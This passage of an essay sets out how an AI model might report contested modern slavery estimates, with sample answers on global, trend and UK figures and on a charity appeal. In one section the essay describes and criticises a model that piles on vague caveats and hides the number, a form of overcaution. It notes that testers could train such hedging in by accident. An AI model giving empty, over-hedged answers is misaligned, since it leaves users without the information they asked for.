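The headline figure with its source is the easiest answer to check, since a user only has to open the report. It also doesn't require the model to judge between experts, which models did unreliably in the workplace chat experiment. And it is short, so someone who copies the number may well copy the producers' names too.

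The drawback is that the decimal point implies too much precision. Taken literally, 49.6 million means a number between 49.55 and 49.65 million, so an error of at most 50,000. The producers' decision about how far to trust self-reports could alone change the total by about 4 million, 80 times as much. Naming the source does not make this uncertainty clear, and the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues showed that adding "an estimated" does not either.

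Nobody has published a suitable range for modern slavery, although statisticians would normally want one and giving a range barely reduced readers' trust in the same experiments. The producers' interval for adult forced labour covers only one component and leaves out most of the error even there. A range the model produced itself would probably be too narrow, as models' ranges usually are.

An assistant cannot safely combine rival estimates into a range. "Between 40.3 and 65.3 million" would join an estimate for 2016 to one for 2021 that uses different victim records, and readers would assume the true number lay in between. Reporting the dispute is easier than giving a range. An answer can state that most countries had no usable survey of forced labour, which explains why an estimate might be wrong.

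"Tens of millions" avoids false precision. It fits all seven headline figures since 1999, although they count different things, and it fits Walby and Francis's proposed total of 65.3 million. It also matches how Seymour and Silverman read the global totals. Using an old edition would not make this answer wrong.

For the same reason, the answer has little content. It would be equally true if the number were 20 million or 90 million, and it leaves out what the number counts. A student or journalist who needs a figure to cite will look elsewhere, perhaps on a page with no caveats. The policy is also hard to apply to countries where even the order of magnitude is in dispute, as in the UK.

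A sound answer sometimes gives no number. Whitehead and Finkelhor, who study very different figures, both recommend this in some cases. It seems worth telling models so explicitly, since most tend to pick an answer even when nothing favours one over another. When asked how many trafficking victims there are in the world, a model should decline to give a total, because the Global Estimates do not measure that number.

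For modern slavery as a whole, however, three organisations have published an estimate and explained their method at length. Withholding it would leave the user with less information than they could find through a search engine. Some users would also take the refusal to mean that the problem is small or that nobody has tried to measure it.

The best policy therefore depends on what researchers have measured. If a documented estimate matches the question, the assistant should round it, state who produced it, the year and what it counts, and add a sentence on why it could be far off. If several estimates conflict, as they do for the UK, the assistant should start with the disagreement. If nobody has measured the quantity, the assistant should say so and offer the closest thing known. Nobody has tested this combination on readers, so the evidence for it is indirect.

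### Doubt about a number and doubt about victims

Survivors may have had to persuade police or immigration officials that what happened to them was real. An answer that begins "These figures are disputed" can sound to them like more disbelief.

Doubt about the global estimate and doubt about victims overlap somewhat, because much of the estimate comes from people's own accounts, and it is unclear whether they report forced labour too readily. But the likely errors, such as misdated memories and different understandings of "forced", do not require anyone to lie. An assistant can direct the doubt at the estimate by writing "researchers had to predict the rate in countries without surveys" rather than "many of these claims are unverified", which would cast doubt on the victims.

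A sound answer can also mention the undisputed fact that the IOM and its partners hold over 156,000 records of trafficking victims they have assisted. That number does not depend on predictions for countries with missing data, so it would still be correct even if the global estimate were badly wrong.

Numbers that are inflated, misdescribed or too low all do harm, so neither the larger nor the smaller number is automatically the kind or cautious choice. A donor who believes that 50 million people are in sex trafficking may overlook the estimated 17.3 million in other forced labour for private employers. Turner warned that a misleading statistic can also damage the whole movement's credibility once someone exposes it. Numbers that are too low also misdirect help. A government that planned services for 10,000 to 13,000 victims, the Home Office's estimate for 2013, would have been badly short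 of places by 2025, when the authorities received over 23,000 referrals.

Some people who want to dismiss the problem will quote any caveat the assistant includes, and no wording can prevent that. A caveat that allows for error in both directions at least gives them less to work with than "the figure may be exaggerated". Leaving the caveat out is also risky, because a reader who later learns about the missing surveys from a hostile source may wonder what else the assistant omitted.

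The UK Statistics Authority tells producers not to restrict the release of statistics because they "make for uncomfortable reading". An assistant likewise shouldn't choose a different number because the subject is sensitive, though it should choose its words carefully. If the user is a victim or is worried about someone who may be one, the answer should focus on where to get help instead of the statistic.

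### Whether advocacy bodies deserve more scrutiny

Campaign groups benefit from large numbers because, as Quirk argued, they compete for attention and money. Campaigns have also spread some of the worst figures in this field. That history is relevant if a reader knows nothing about a number except who published it.

But other producers have interests too. The Global Estimates include 3.9 million people in forced labour imposed by states, and those states have reason to prefer a lower figure. A government may want the problem to look large when it is preparing a new law and small when it is defending its record. Companies would rather not find forced labour in their supply chains. The UK Statistics Authority's definition of statistical independence gives political and commercial pressures as examples of conflicts of interest. An assistant that questioned only campaigners would miss both kinds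 of pressure and add to models' existing tendency to favour government sources.

A motive also shows only the direction in which a number might be wrong, so judging whether it probably is wrong, and by how much, requires looking at the method. It therefore makes sense to ask every producer the same questions, as in the table, which covers three estimates.

| | Global Estimates: 49.6 million worldwide | Home Office: 10,000 to 13,000 in the UK | Global Slavery Index: 122,000 in the UK |
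|---|---|---|---|
| Possible interest | Raising awareness | Winning support for a new law | Raising awareness |
| Main evidence | Surveys, victim records, documents and predictions | Overlap between lists of potential victims | Surveys and a model of vulnerability |
| Can outsiders repeat the calculation? | Only partly, without the survey answers | Largely, from the published overlaps | No, without the survey answers |
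| Published uncertainty | Intervals for some components | A range that critics consider much too narrow | None for the 2023 country figures |

The Home Office's estimate is the easiest to check, which is why Whitehead and colleagues could show how fragile it was. Openness helps other people find errors, but it does not make a number right. Walk Free's estimate for the UK deserves limited confidence because outsiders cannot reproduce it and it came without a range, and the same would be true if a ministry had published it.

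Someone can apply the same standard to everyone and still trust some producers less than others. The UK Statistics Authority observes that audiences consider an organisation's track record. A charity, ministry or company that has repeatedly published unsupported figures has earned less trust. Motive should count for more when a producer keeps its method secret, because there is little else to judge by.

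An assistant should also apply the standard to how it describes its sources. Writing "the campaign group Walk Free" but only "the Home Office" suggests that only one of them has an interest in the number. The assistant should either describe both briefly or just name them.

### "How many people are in modern slavery?"

A sound answer could read:

> The main global estimate, by the International Labour Organization, Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration, is that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriage. Most countries had no usable survey of forced labour, so the true total could be many millions higher or lower.

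The rounded number comes first because it is what the user asked for. The exact figure appears once, next to the names of its producers, so that the user can search for it. The answer should name all three organisations, since crediting only "the UN" or only "Walk Free" would be incomplete. The names should be in the text as well as in a link, because many readers will not open the link.

Two caveats are worth including. Separating forced labour from forced marriage prevents the most common misunderstanding of what the number counts. The last sentence gives a reason for the uncertainty and an idea of its size. "Many millions" is vague, but it is more informative than "somewhat higher or lower", the kind of wording that reduced readers' trust most in the experiments. Some loss of trust in the number is appropriate here because the number is uncertain.

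The answer leaves out the producers' confidence interval because including it would make the estimate look more precise than it is. It also omits the weighting of self-reports, the earlier editions and the names of critics, which the assistant can supply if the user asks how the estimate works. The right caveat depends on the user's purpose. Someone dividing a budget between regions needs to know that the regional figures are less reliable than the total. If a user asks about "trafficking victims", the assistant should explain that this estimate does not measure trafficking before giving any number.

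If there is room for only one sentence, as with a voice assistant, most of this can still survive:

> About 50 million people were in forced labour or forced marriage in 2021, according to the ILO, Walk Free and the IOM, though that estimate could be off by many millions.

### An answer with too many hedges

An assistant can fail the same user by being too careful:

> Modern slavery has no universally agreed definition, and estimates vary widely depending on the methodology, so any figure warrants caution. Some organisations have suggested that around 50 million people may be affected, but others dispute this, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Many cases go unreported. Official sources provide accurate, up-to-date information.

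This answer is about as long as the sound one, but it gives the number only after 40 words. Although hardly anything in it is false, almost every caveat would fit any other social statistic just as well, so the user does not learn what is wrong with this one. It refers to "some organisations" when the three producers are easy to name, and says "others dispute this" without identifying them or their objections. It gives no year, and it mentions definitions without explaining which one the 50 million figure uses.

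The last sentence is the most misleading because it implies that official sources have an accurate number, when the disputed estimate comes partly from two UN agencies. A user who follows the advice will probably find the same 49.6 million and trust it more.

A developer could easily train a model to hedge everything by accident. This will happen if testers penalise confident mistakes but not empty caution. Testers would do better to score whether an answer says who produced the figure, in what year and using what definition, and gives a specific reason for doubt, because general warnings would then earn no credit.

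### "Has it got worse since 2016?"

> It isn't clear. The estimate rose from 40.3 million people in 2016 to 49.6 million in 2021, but the researchers surveyed more countries the second time and asked more detailed questions about forced labour. When they recalculated the two largest parts of the estimate on a more comparable basis, the increase in those parts shrank from 9.6 million to 3.4 million. The International Labour Organization, Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration, which produced the estimates, wrote in 2022 that the situation appeared to be worsening. Other researchers doubt that the figures can show a trend.

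The user asked a yes-or-no question, so the answer starts with the closest thing to a yes or no that the evidence supports. If it started with the two totals, many people would stop reading and conclude that modern slavery had grown by nearly a quarter. The totals still belong in the answer, because the user has probably seen them and will want to know why they don't show whether modern slavery has grown.

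The recalculated increase is the most important caveat. It comes from the producers' own methodology volume, so the user doesn't have to trust their critics to accept it, and it shows roughly how much the changes in coverage mattered. The assistant should attribute the claim of a worsening situation to the producers without adding its own judgment. It should not present the 3.4 million as the true increase, because the recalculation could not correct for the longer questionnaire.

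The answer should not offer explanations such as the pandemic, conflict or climate change, however plausible, because the evidence has not established the increase they would explain. When a question assumes the increase, as in "Why has modern slavery risen by 10 million?", the assistant should correct that premise before discussing anything that might make people more vulnerable.

### "How many victims are there in the UK?"

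> There is no reliable current figure. In 2025, police forces, charities and other organisations referred over 23,000 potential victims to the authorities. That number leaves out people nobody has found and includes some whose cases the authorities will reject. Walk Free, an anti-slavery group, estimated that 122,000 people were in forced labour or forced marriage in the UK on any given day in 2021, but that estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. The Home Office, the government's interior ministry, estimated 10,000 to 13,000 victims for 2013, which is now out of date.

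This answer begins with the lack of a reliable figure, because any single number would mislead. It then gives the count of referrals, which is the most recent number and the least dependent on a model. Each number appears with its year and producer, and is identified as a count or an estimate.

The Home Office's estimate is worth including, even though it is the easiest to leave out, because the user may well come across it elsewhere and a government figure looks authoritative. Stating its year is enough to stop someone from using it as a current figure.

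The phrase "a factor of two or more" replaces Seymour and Silverman's approximate range, which would require explaining how they calculated it. The rougher wording is also safer and easier to remember.

An assistant should not average the three numbers. Taking the middle of the Home Office's range, the average is

(11,500 + 23,000 + 122,000) ÷ 3 ≈ 52,000

The three numbers measure different things, so this compromise is less sensible than it looks. The answer also doesn't need the statistical argument about overlapping lists. If the user asks specifically about trafficking in the UK, the first sentence should become "There is no estimate of how many people are trafficked in the UK", unless a search finds one produced since 2023.

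### "Write a charity appeal using the 50 million figure"

This user wants persuasion, and there is nothing wrong with providing it. Users can override OpenAI's default of objectivity by explicitly asking for a particular perspective. In a similar case from an earlier edition of the company's rules, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. The approved reply argues only that side but attributes its evidence to major medical bodies, so the request for persuasion does not remove the need for a source.

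A sound appeal could read:

> About 50 million people are in modern slavery, according to the latest global estimate. Some work for employers who hold back their wages so that they cannot leave. Others are in marriages they never agreed to. Your gift can help someone find a safe place to sleep and a lawyer. Please give today.
>
> Source: International Labour Organization, Walk Free and International Organization for Migration, 2022. The estimate covers people in forced labour or forced marriage on any given day in 2021.

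Outside the appeal, the assistant should add a short note to the user:

> The estimate doesn't measure trafficking, so the words "modern slavery" need to stay if you edit this. I've assumed that your charity offers housing and legal help, so that line will need changing if it doesn't.

The appeal begins with the number because the user asked for it, then briefly describes the two conditions it covers. It omits the range and any account of the missing surveys. Seymour and Silverman's defence of a single figure as a call to action fits this case well, since a reader deciding whether to give £20 is unlikely to decide differently if the true number is 35 million. A source line still gives the figure's definition, year and producers, and barely weakens the appeal.

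The note is useful because a charity worker would probably want to know about the mistake before printing a leaflet. Under a passage of OpenAI's new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, but should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. Here, the model should raise the point once and leave the edit to the user. It should not lecture the user on survey methods, and refusing to write the appeal would be worse.

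The assistant leaves out the claim that modern slavery is rising, which would make the appeal more urgent, because the evidence does not establish it. It also does not invent a named survivor, because readers would take the story as true, or promise that a donation will free someone, because it knows nothing about the charity's results.

If the user then asks to change the opening to "50 million trafficked children", the assistant should not write it. Anthropic's ranking of ethical conduct above helpfulness also supports refusing, but the assistant can still help. The producers estimate that 12.3 million of the people in modern slavery are children, so the assistant can offer "About 50 million people are in modern slavery, and about 12 million of them are children". This accurately reports the estimate and may well be just as useful to the charity.
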